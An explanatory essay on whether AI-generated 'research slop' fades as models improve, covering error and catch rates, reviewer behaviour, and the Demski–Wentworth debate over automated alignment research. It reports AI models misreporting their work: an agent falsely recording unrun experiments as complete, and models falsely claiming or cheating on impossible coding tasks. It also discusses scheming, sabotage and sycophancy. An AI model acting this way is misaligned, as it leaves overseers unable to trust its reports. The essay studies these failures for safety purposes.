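# Whether research slop diminishes as AI models become more capable

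## What is research slop, and what is the dispute about?

Research slop is AI-generated research that looks plausible but is wrong, unsupported or empty. It can be a mathematical proof with a hidden gap or a scientific paper whose results do not match its experiments. Some people who work on AI expect research slop to diminish as models improve, while others expect the errors to become fewer but harder to spot.

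The word "slop" began with ordinary web content. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped to spread it in 2024 as a counterpart to "spam", applies it to AI content that is unrequested and unreviewed. Merriam-Webster made it the 2025 Word of the Year, as MINT Lab's *AI Slop* recounts, and defined it by low quality and production in bulk. Research slop fits neither description well, because a laboratory may have asked for the work, a reviewer may have read it closely, and it may look very good. The term "careless speech", cited in the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*, is closer. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell use it for AI output that has subtle inaccuracies and a confident tone. Scientists have begun to use similar language, such as "science slop" in the blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*.

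No agreed test exists for slop in general. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty et al., 2025), which drew on interviews with experts in language technology, writing and philosophy, found that yes-or-no judgements of whether a text is slop are somewhat subjective. Research slop is easier to identify when the question is whether a claim is true, because whether an agent ran an experiment is a matter of fact. Whether a paper is empty remains a matter of judgement, since every sentence can be accurate and the paper can still tell a specialist nothing.

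### An experiment that never ran

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and 68 of the 135 results were judged to contain false claims of completed work. One run shows how such a claim can arise. An agent using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script covered those families at only one setting. The agent then wrote another script to check that every experiment had finished, and based it on the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent continued to rely on that result in its later reviews.

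Suppose the finished paper contains the sentence "we tested all four families at both settings". The sentence is false whoever wrote it, but the right term for it depends on how it got into the paper.

### Slop, fraud, honest error and deception

A scientist who knew that four runs were missing and wrote the sentence anyway would be committing fraud, which requires a person who knows that a claim is false and means to mislead. A scientist who misread a spreadsheet would have made an honest error. If an AI system wrote the sentence because its own check was faulty, the result is research slop, and nobody need have intended anything. (A person who submits AI-written results knowing them to be false is back to fraud, with slop as the raw material.)

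Slop resembles honest error more than fraud. When a human author makes an error, readers can usually ask what happened. But *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who rely on an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files.

Deliberate deception by a model is a separate worry. Researchers call a model "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, the definition used in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). A scheming model might leave out four experiments because their results would expose it. That would be sabotage, and the remedy would have to address the model's goals as well as its competence.

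The line between slop and scheming is not always sharp. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They call this "lying", but their definition of scheming allows that a model can misbehave in isolated cases without a long-term hidden plan, and they count such cases among the errors of today's models. On that reading, a false claim of completion is slop unless there is evidence of a hidden objective.

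Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer some evidence on which kind of failure is common. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers that Lee and colleagues had collected. Among the numbers without proper support, about four in five existed somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The grading criteria for overt cheating, such as typing a result directly into the code, were almost never met. These results look more like confusion than fabrication, but they don't rule out deliberate misreporting, since an agent that searched for the most flattering number would leave much the same trace.

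### The working vocabulary

A *research agent* is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research with little human help. In Lee and colleagues' study, for instance, each agent received a paper with its code and data, plus a direction from a scientist, and returned a new paper with its own code and logs.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to grade all 135 papers, including the 15 that GPT-6 Astra had written. The grading included an *integrity check* of whether each paper truthfully described the work done, whatever its scientific merit. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company grade a sample of 30 papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, so the count of 68 false claims should not be treated as exact. A judge can also miss a mistake because it learned the same misconception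 from the same training data as the model that wrote the paper. Researchers call such shared mistakes *correlated errors*.

Several kinds of error have names of their own:

- A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. The alternative is *abstention*, where the model declines to answer because it is unsure.
- A *misattribution* is a real number with the wrong origin: an accuracy figure from one model's test run that turns up in the paper as another model's score.
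- An *overclaim* makes a result sound stronger, newer or more complete than the work supports, as when an agent tests a method on two materials and writes that it works for metals in general.

Two measures of error are often confused. The *error rate* is the share of outputs, or of claims within them, that are wrong. If an agent writes 100 papers and 20 are wrong, its error rate is 20%. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that review identifies as wrong. If reviewers flag 15 of those 20 papers, the catch rate is 75%. The other five are *undetected errors*. They pass review, and people accept them as results. Catch rates are harder to measure in practice, because someone has to know independently which papers were wrong. Experimenters can know this if they plant the mistakes themselves, but journal editors don't know in advance which new submissions are wrong.

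The *evaluator gap* is the difference between the errors a model can produce and those its reviewers can catch. For example, a proof falls into this gap if its one bad step would take a specialist a week to find and its reviewer has only an afternoon.

How wide the gap gets depends heavily on the kind of work. A *crisp task* has a result that people can check with a clear and reliable test. Examples include writing code to a precise specification and writing a *formal proof*, which uses a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A *fuzzy task* has no clear test of success, and human judgement of the result is unreliable. An example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system that does not exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues use "fuzzy" more broadly and call this difficult kind "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". The qualification matters because some tasks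 without a written rule are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph has a bus in it.

### What "more capable" means

A claim about better models needs a measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models score higher when they do well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, because only the differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gap represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

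OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 in Epoch AI's table, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists it at 167. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, so the gain of 17 points in the thirteen months after GPT-5 is close to the gain of 20 in the fourteen months before it. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points (Claude Fable 5, at about 162, has a 90% interval from 159 to 166), but a 17-point difference is well outside that uncertainty.

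A benchmark needs some way to mark answers, so the index favours crisp tasks. Its 17-point rise is good evidence that models solve more problems of the kind people can mark. It doesn't show how much better they have become at research that people struggle to mark, which is the question in dispute.

### The two positions

On one view, slop is a temporary weakness. A model that produces convincing nonsense does not work very well yet, and a better model will produce less of it. A commenter under Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) calls producing slop and not working very well almost synonymous. Better models can also be better reviewers, and so catch more of the slop that remains.

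Demski and John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, hold the opposing view that models are becoming convincing faster than they are becoming truthful. On this view, stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are subtler and reviewers miss them.

Both sides accept that the error rate may fall. They disagree mainly about the catch rate, and about whether one rate can fall faster than the other.

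### Why AI laboratories need an answer

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to check whether they do. Its most ambitious goal is to align superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Bowkis and colleagues describe a leading proposal for doing this, which is to hand a growing share of the research to AI agents.

Under the proposal, human researchers and copies of the current agent study how to align the next one. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, given all the evidence, of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor, with humans doing less of the work each round. An undetected error in one assessment can thus result in an unsafe agent working on the next.

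Parts of this are already happening. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes automated researchers working on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

A programme of this kind can fail because the researchers and their agents find no method that works, in which case the laboratory knows it has no solution. Research slop would produce a worse outcome, in which the laboratory wrongly believes it has aligned the next agent. This could happen even if no agent schemed and no person was dishonest.

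Most sciences recover from mistakes like that because later experiments or practical failures expose them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this. A laboratory cannot safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so researchers have to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. If they judge too optimistically, the laboratory may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

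## Can errors become rarer and still be missed more often?

Yes, a model can make fewer errors while its reviewers miss more of them. This doesn't always make the accepted research less reliable, because the number of undetected errors can rise while their share of accepted work falls.

### From error rate to accepted errors

Call the error rate *e* and the catch rate *d*. A further quantity, *f*, is the share of sound work that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose each paper gets one review and reviewers either accept or reject it. The chance that a paper is wrong and gets accepted is e(1 − d). The chance that it is sound and gets accepted is (1 − e)(1 − f). Accepted work contains nothing else, so the share of it that is wrong is:

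e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Doctors use the same formula for diagnostic tests. If a wrong paper is like a patient with a disease, and a rejection is like a positive test, then *e* is the prevalence of the disease and *d* is the sensitivity of the test. The share of accepted work that is wrong corresponds to the chance that a patient has the disease despite a negative result. (This is one minus the test's "negative predictive value".)

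*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test that detects 72% of prostate cancers and correctly clears 93% of men without one. If an 80-year-old man has an 80% chance of cancer before the test, he still has a 55% chance after a negative result. (Elsewhere the article implies 47%, but the test's sensitivity and specificity give 55%.) A 25-year-old who started at 0.5% has a chance well below 1% after the same result. Similarly, a reviewer's approval means little unless one knows how often the author is wrong.

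A higher *f* means more sound work is rejected, which leaves fewer good papers to outnumber the bad ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, reports that rule-based checkers of maths answers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, so their *f* is 7% to 14%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation.

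The formula covers a single round of review. More errors get through if an author resubmits until someone accepts. Extra reviewers help less if they share blind spots, and *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this case.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An old model writes 100 papers, and 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of the wrong papers and reject 10% of the sound ones. A new model also writes 100 papers, and only 10 are wrong, but its errors are subtler, so reviewers catch just 40% of the wrong papers. They still reject 10% of the sound ones.

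| Invented figures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong papers written | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong papers accepted | 5 | 6 |
| Sound papers accepted | 45 | 81 |
| Share of accepted papers that are wrong | 10% | 6.9% |

Errors became five times rarer, but the share that reviewers missed rose from 10% to 60%, so the number of undetected errors rose from five to six. A randomly chosen accepted paper is still less likely to be wrong than before, because 36 more sound papers were accepted.

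For the share to return to 10%, reviewers would have to accept nine of the ten wrong papers alongside the 81 sound ones, a catch rate of only 10%. They would then be rejecting wrong and sound papers equally often, which is no better than random selection. As long as reviewers reject wrong papers more often than sound ones, the share of accepted papers that are wrong can't exceed the model's error rate. If 1% of a model's papers are wrong, at most 1% of its accepted papers are wrong, however subtle the errors are.

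The example favors the optimists, though, because the new model's error rate is no higher than the share of errors that used to get past review. If the new model erred 20% of the time, the catch rate would only have to fall from 90% to 60% to bring the share back to 10%.

According to *Odds Law* (2026), review multiplies the odds that a paper is sound (the ratio of sound papers to wrong ones) by (1 − f)/(1 − d). For the old model, review improves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. For the new model, the odds start at 9:1 and review raises them only to 13.5:1. The new model's papers are reliable almost entirely because the model writes few wrong ones, so reviewers would offer little protection if the model moved on to problems it often gets wrong.

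The share matters more to someone relying on a single paper, while the count matters more when one wrong result can invalidate a larger conclusion. Suppose a conclusion holds only if every paper behind it is right, and errors are independent. If it rests on ten of the old model's accepted papers, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong. With ten of the new model's papers the chance is 51%, but with thirty it is 88%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety assessments based on AI research may draw on much larger bodies of evidence than human researchers could produce.

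### Why the catch rate might fall

The drop from 90% to 40% was an assumption, but there is some evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic mistakes, whereas strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

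The stronger model's accepted answers were not necessarily worse. On one set of 181 fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before review. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points. As in the invented example, the better model stayed ahead, but by less than you would expect from its error rate. These models are now old and every problem had a known answer, so the figures may not apply to research.

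The catch rate can also fall when errors are no subtler than before, because reviewers check less when a model has a good record. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. In one case, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, the best policy lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whatever the model's error rate. The reviewer catches about 92% of errors when one draft in ten is wrong, but only 58% when one in fifty is. Until its error rate falls below the threshold, a better model saves time but doesn't reduce the errors left in the finished work. The share of drafts let through with errors stays exactly constant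 only under Lijo's assumptions about how checking finds errors. Under other assumptions, it shifts as the model's error rate changes.

That reviewer knows how often the author is wrong. Lijo also tested a misinformed reviewer by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a planted wrong figure. The model caught all 12 when the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, but missed nine when the prompt gave the rate as 3%. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so the difference came entirely from how much it checked. The test used one model, with the costs of checking and of missed errors written into its prompt, and people may behave differently.

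Something similar may happen in people. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants caught 12 of 24 such defects when the agent had failed visibly on the task just before, but one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and the order of the hidden defect and the visible failure made almost no difference overall. If the pattern holds, though, more reliable agents would give people fewer of the visible failures that put them on guard.

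Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

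The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses, perhaps because the task was easy, and Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which the sensitivity of diagnostic tests hardly changed with prevalence. Errors in AI research are also far more common than the targets in cancer screening and baggage checks, which turn up well under 1% of the time, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. About half of the agent-written papers in Lee and colleagues' study contained a false claim. The fourfold increase is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers of research would miss errors.

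### More papers and harder problems

If the rates stay the same, ten times as many papers means ten times as many undetected errors. When the new model in the invented example writes 1,000 papers instead of 100, reviewers accept 60 wrong ones instead of six, though the share of accepted papers that are wrong remains 6.9%.

The rates may not stay the same, because the number of reviewers doesn't grow with the number of papers. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under pressure to get through large volumes of AI work to catch fewer mistakes. In an extreme case, a journal that can review only 100 of the 1,000 papers and accepts the rest unread would publish 96 wrong papers, or 9.7% of everything it published. Volume alone would have undone most of the improvement from 10% to 6.9%.

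People also give better models harder work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of a model's tasks are easy and it gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 20% are hard and it gets 40% of those wrong. Overall, 9.6% of its results are wrong. The next model has half the error rate on both kinds of task, but 70% of its tasks are hard. The overall error rate rises to 14.3%, even though the new model is better at both easy and hard tasks. With these error rates, the new model's overall rate is higher than the old one's whenever hard tasks make up more than about 45% of its work.

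Errors on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks would halve over this period, while users would find more errors in the work they received. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors and reject 10% of sound work in both cases, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 6.6% to 10%.

Harder work may also affect review. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges rejected more correct answers as problems became harder, but found no clear trend in how many wrong answers they caught. If reviewers in the invented example wrongly rejected 30% of correct papers instead of 10%, the share of accepted papers that are wrong would rise from 10% to 12.5%, even if no more wrong papers were accepted.

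### What a study would need to report

To help settle the dispute, a study would have to compare at least two generations of models and report, for each:

- the error rate, separately for easy and hard tasks
- the catch rate, measured on errors that the model itself made
- the share of sound work that reviewers wrongly rejected
- how much work the model produced, and how much of it was hard
- how long reviewers had, and what they knew about the model's record

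The catch rate must be measured on the model's own errors because Zhou and colleagues' results show how much it depends on the author. Planted errors are easier to count, but Lijo cautions that they can make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are.

Most studies report only the error rate. If review is better than chance, the share of accepted work that is wrong can't exceed that rate, but the rate doesn't show whether reviewers miss errors more often. Even studies that include review can leave out missed errors. GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, accounts for the time experts spend reviewing a model's work but, as Lijo points out, assumes that they miss nothing.

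Medical research has a related problem. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, most evaluations of diagnostic tests focus on sensitivity and specificity, but clinicians need to know what a given result implies about the patient.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closer to providing the evidence this dispute needs. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how often the answering models were right, how often AI reviewers accepted correct and incorrect answers, and what share of the accepted answers were correct. They define the gain from review as that last share minus the answering model's original accuracy. In the invented example, this gain is 40 percentage points for the old model and about three for the new one.

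## What are the arguments for and against slop fading as models improve?

Much of the case against fading comes from a post John Wentworth published in January 2025. Wentworth thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely to come from a mistake than from scheming, which is what many people who fear a catastrophe worry about most. In his scenario, an early powerful AI proposes a plausible way to align superintelligence, people accept it, and the proposal doesn't work.

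### A plausible non-solution

Demski quotes the core of Wentworth's argument in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, which he wrote in response. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A laboratory builds an AI that can speed up research, and its alignment team uses the AI to work out how to align superintelligence.
2. The AI produces some slop, which looks fine at first glance.
3. The team can't test a proposed solution on a real superintelligence without risking catastrophe.
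4. So the team is likely to accept a solution that doesn't work, and the laboratory goes ahead because of it.

Wentworth adds that a team that has only worked with today's models may not know what a good solution looks like. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, the AI may have improved itself so much that the mistake can no longer be fixed.

Finding an argument that satisfies a particular group of researchers is probably easier than finding a correct one, so a search for reassuring arguments may turn up a flawed one first. Proof that the AI isn't scheming wouldn't prevent this, and asking the AI to criticise its own proposal might not help either.

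The dispute is over the second step, which assumes that a more capable system would still produce slop. Wentworth extrapolates this from how AI behaves now, and nothing else in the argument supports it.

One commenter under Demski's post replies that the story doesn't need slop. Building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, partly because trial and error works for the unaligned kind, so people will be able to build one before they know how to align it. If their AI assistants fail to close that gap, the commenter expects people to go ahead anyway, whether the assistants write convincing nonsense or admit that they don't know. People can also wrongly convince themselves, without help from AI, that they have solved alignment, as the commenter thinks the AI researcher Yann LeCun already has.

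Demski agrees that sharing ways to reduce slop would be a bad idea if laboratories would go ahead whatever their own AI told them, because those methods would also make AI more powerful. But he thinks it is much better for an AI to say "I don't know" than to give a convincing wrong answer. A laboratory that hears "I don't know" at least has a reason to stop. This part of the disagreement is about how laboratories would behave, so it affects how much slop matters but not whether it fades.

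### Convincing faster than truthful

Demski offers a reason to expect slop to persist, which Wentworth's story needs. His argument can be put like this:

1. When a convincing answer and a correct answer differ, current training methods tend to produce the convincing one.
2. Better models are better at whatever their training encourages.
3. So the errors left in a better model's work are harder to find.

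His evidence comes from using AI in his own mathematical research. When he described a technical problem and asked for a solution, he often got a plausible-looking proof that assumed, in one of its steps, what it was supposed to prove. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him. OpenAI's o1 seemed better in that its proofs looked more convincing and he took longer to find the flaws.

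Because the models could discuss established mathematics fluently, Demski would have expected them to write mostly valid steps and then fail to reach the conclusion, leaving a proof that was easy to recognise as incomplete. Instead, they reached the conclusion by a clever argument with a hole in it. This suggests to him that something in their training favours looking finished over being right, though he says he doesn't know the explanation.

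These are one researcher's impressions of models that are long out of date, and he didn't time himself or count errors. But they describe the pattern pessimists expect, in which each new model's mistakes take longer to find.

Demski also describes watching a software developer try a tool that was supposed to build whole applications from a short description. After a few simple examples, it seemed like magic to the developer, but almost all of that enthusiasm was gone within a few hours. The developer thought the tool worked well mainly on the sort of example people try first. Demski expects later tools to stay impressive for days or weeks before their flaws show, and eventually for months or years. They could do so by getting better at passing early tests, without solving the underlying problem.

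Demski himself points out a limit to his argument. A colleague predicted that a forthcoming model would write flawed proofs that Demski couldn't fault without a team of mathematicians. Demski disagreed, because he could ask the model for a version that a computer can check, and count the proof as a failure if the model couldn't supply one. The computer checks every step, so a flawed proof can't pass just by being convincing. Most research has no equivalent check, so this safeguard works much better for mathematics than for, say, interpreting a safety experiment.

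### Is slop just what weak AI produces?

The main objection in the comments is that Demski treats power and slop as separate qualities, when slop is simply what weak AI produces:

1. Slop is work that looks good but doesn't achieve its purpose.
2. A powerful AI is one that achieves difficult purposes.
3. So the more powerful an AI is, the less slop it produces.

The commenter applies this to Demski's scenario, in which a future model called GPT7 persuades people to adopt inadequate safety measures and humans later go extinct. If AI has wiped out humanity, the commenter says, its slop can't be too bad. Demski answers that his scenario involves two systems. GPT7 only has to persuade people that weak safety measures are good enough. A later and far more powerful system, which people build while relying on those measures, does the harm.

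That answer leads to a harder question. If GPT7's ideas are so poor, how does anyone get from GPT7 to the more powerful system? The objection then becomes:

1. An AI whose ideas about safety are slop will also have slop for ideas about improving AI.
2. Slop ideas about improving AI don't work.
3. So an AI that can't do sound safety work can't improve itself either.

Demski replies that bad ideas do less damage where people can test them quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI suggests 100 ways to make its successor more capable and 100 ways to keep it safe, and that only five on each list work. Engineers can try all the capability ideas, measure the results and keep the five that work. Nobody can test the safety ideas this way, so the team picks the five that sound best. The successor becomes more capable and no safer, even though the AI was equally sloppy about both.

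The AI can also learn from the quick tests, and so become better at predicting short-term results than long-term ones. Demski prefers to distinguish between short-term and long-term effects instead of between capability and safety. A change that raises a model's test scores today but causes trouble in a year would pass every quick test.

Another commenter doubts that slop could be a lasting technical problem, because it contains little information. Recent models learn partly from text that other models generated, and the commenter doesn't see how they could improve much further if that text were mostly slop. Continued progress would then suggest that slop is declining. But developers can filter generated text by keeping only correct maths answers or programs that run, so progress made this way is weak evidence that slop is declining in subjects where no such filter exists.

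Another argument in the thread is that slop has to disappear eventually, because a superintelligence would need to understand complicated subjects correctly, which is more or less the opposite of producing slop. Whatever improvement takes AI to superintelligence should therefore remove slop on the way.

Demski is concerned about what happens before then. He pictures tasks on a map, with easy ones in the middle and harder ones further out. If a model extrapolates well, its performance declines gradually towards the edge of the map, but if it extrapolates poorly, there is a cliff, where tasks go from almost solved to not solved at all over a short distance. People test the model on tasks before the cliff, find it very competent, and assume it stays competent beyond, and the model may not detect the cliff either.

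Both sides could agree that a superintelligence would not produce slop. They would still disagree about whether people will start relying on AI for alignment research before or after slop disappears.

### Can a model do good work and still write slop?

Another argument for fading is that a sufficiently capable AI should be able to recognize its own slop. A person who pads out an essay knows that it is padding, so an AI at least as good at alignment research as a competent human should know when it is writing slop. If it is also trying to avoid slop, it can write something better.

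Wentworth rejects the inference that a model able to do good research will recognise its own slop. A *base model* has learned only to predict how a piece of text continues. A strong one may produce excellent research when the text begins like the work of an excellent researcher, but if the text begins like the work of a mediocre one, the most accurate continuation is mediocre research. The prediction task doesn't require the model to consider what a better author would have written, so it can produce slop without recognising it. Even a model that could recognise slop would need a reason to avoid it, which training provides only if it rewards sound work more than work that merely looks sound.

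AI companies usually train a base model further before releasing it, so that it gives answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. This should push it away from imitating mediocre authors. Wentworth's example therefore shows that ability doesn't guarantee good work, but it doesn't show how often current models fall short of their ability.

Demski says in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that he sees slop partly as a problem of training bringing out the wrong behaviour. The critic in the comments objects that if a model has learned the right answer but outputs sycophantic slop, it is mediocre for practical purposes, and there is little point in crediting it with abilities nobody can use.

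That reply makes part of the dispute depend on what "more capable" means. If it means better at all research, including research that people can't easily check, then more capable models produce less slop by definition. If it means scoring higher on benchmarks, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, then more capable models may or may not produce less slop.

### Would breakthroughs elsewhere settle it?

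If an AI solved old puzzles in physics or biology and made surprising predictions that turned out to be true, people would know that it could produce more than slop. They might then reasonably trust the same AI on alignment. The argument is:

1. Discoveries that survive testing show that a model can do sound and original research.
2. A model that can do this in one field can probably do it in others.
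3. So such discoveries would be good evidence that its alignment research is sound.

Wentworth expects the discoveries but doubts the second step. In his view, the same AI could produce real breakthroughs in fields where results are easy to verify and still produce slop in alignment. Hard-to-verify problems are a different class, and skill may not carry over from one class to the other. Training could also widen the difference, because an answer that plays to evaluators' predictable biases can score higher than a better answer, and training will then encourage it. Playing to those biases doesn't work when there is a test. He thinks today's models already fit this pattern, since they do their most impressive work in maths and programming competitions.

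Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar hope, that training models on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will improve them on everything else. Supporters can point to writing, which models already do well even though it has no answer key. But Bowkis and colleagues think writing is a poor test of the idea, because people are good at judging it. Developers can train models directly on those judgements, so the models' writing skill need not have come from training on maths or code.

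They also consider training on a checkable task that closely resembles the one people care about. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to mark, and hope that it learns what makes models honest. This might work, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the AI will have learned to predict the results of unreliable tests.

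Breakthroughs in physics would still be some evidence. A system that could plan experiments and reject its own bad ideas in physics would probably keep some of those abilities in other subjects. However, people hear about the discoveries that passed a test, while the failures mostly go unreported. A list of successes therefore shows what a model can do at its best, but not how often it is wrong when nobody can check.

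### Why AI research might hide more errors than human research

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. In the nineteenth century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that expert judgement can be wrong across a whole field. They then argue that automated alignment research will be worse than the human kind:

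1. Alignment research includes important tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
2. AI agents that learn from human judgement will repeat its mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
3. Several features of AI agents make their mistakes harder to spot than human ones.
4. So AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research.

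Their paper's abstract lists four such features. The paper says little about how these change as models improve, but the way each one works suggests how it might.

**Optimisation pressure.** When developers train a model on human approval, they train away the errors that people notice. The errors that people miss remain, and may even earn approval. Bowkis and colleagues say that this could make errors harder to spot over time. The problem probably grows with the amount of training on human approval, not with capability itself. A developer who made a model more capable by training it only on tasks with reliable tests would add much less of this pressure.

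**Alien mistakes.** AI agents can make mistakes that would hardly occur to a person. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing its purpose to the model being tested. Models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so an agent could leak the same information in ways a human reviewer would never think to check. This problem probably shrinks as models improve, because obvious blunders like the file name should become rarer and reviewers can learn to look for them, but the mistakes that remain might be just as strange.

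People might be unable to follow a method for aligning superintelligence if it depends on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than any person could read. Reviewers would then have no way to find a mistake in the argument. This problem may hardly exist yet, but it will almost certainly grow as models improve, because only a very capable model could produce such an argument.

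**Correlated research.** Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers set by training) and training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If each paper independently had a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. But if the shared theory has a 20% chance of being false, and all ten papers mislead when it is, the chance is at least 20%. This problem should stay about the same as models improve, because copies of a better model would still share weights and training data. It would matter more if AI did a larger share of the research, and less if a laboratory used several models with different training.

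The paper's introduction adds a fifth feature, the volume of research, which grows as agents become faster and cheaper. More papers mean more undetected errors, and also more hidden connections between papers that reviewers would need to find.

This argument doesn't show that slop gets worse as models improve, because Bowkis and colleagues compare AI research with human research rather than one generation of AI with the next. AI research could hide more errors than human research in every generation and still improve each time. That depends on how the features that grow weigh against the combined effect of the features that shrink and the falling error rate, which the paper doesn't estimate.

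Their evidence about current models is also mixed. They report that cheating and false claims seem to get worse on harder tasks, and cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. But they say many current errors are relatively easy to catch, though they expect this to change as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

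### Models that check their own thinking

The most direct argument for fading says that models will learn to catch their own mistakes. *Metacognition* means thinking about one's own thinking. Someone who stops to double-check a calculation, or looks for the best case against a favourite conclusion, is using metacognition. Much of the skill lies in remembering to do this at the right moment. The argument goes:

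1. Models produce slop largely because they check their own reasoning less well than careful people do.
2. Developers can improve this checking, through training or through software that makes a model review its work.
3. They have good commercial reasons to do so, because customers who want a model to do a job need correct answers.
4. So future models will remove more of their errors before a reviewer sees them.

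A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* suggests building agents that review their important decisions for serious errors and for any departure from their central goals. Similarly, the qualities Demski hopes to give AI include a readiness to correct its mistakes instead of defending them and an awareness of what it doesn't know.

He thinks awareness is hard for current models because of how they work. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. Those probabilities may be spread over several words because the model hasn't learned a fact, such as the year of a battle, or because it has learned the fact but could phrase it in several ways. Both kinds of uncertainty affect the same probabilities, so the model has no natural way to distinguish them and may state a guess as confidently as a fact it has learned.

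Demski doesn't think slop is permanent, but he thinks that scaling up current approaches won't be enough to remove it, and that researchers will have to understand its causes and design something better. He imagines a method that makes a model use what it knows wherever it is relevant. With this method, a future model would assess its safety proposals realistically instead of simply arguing for them. He thinks AI progress would be faster overall but also significantly safer. He calls the method unrealistically good, so the story illustrates his hope and isn't a forecast.

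Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is the main difficulty for this argument. A model with excellent metacognition might notice a flaw in its user's favourite theory and still not mention it, because its training has rewarded agreement. Better checking helps only with errors that the model would correct if it noticed them. On this view, sycophantic slop could persist even as models become more competent, and better self-checking might improve code a great deal but conversations only slightly.

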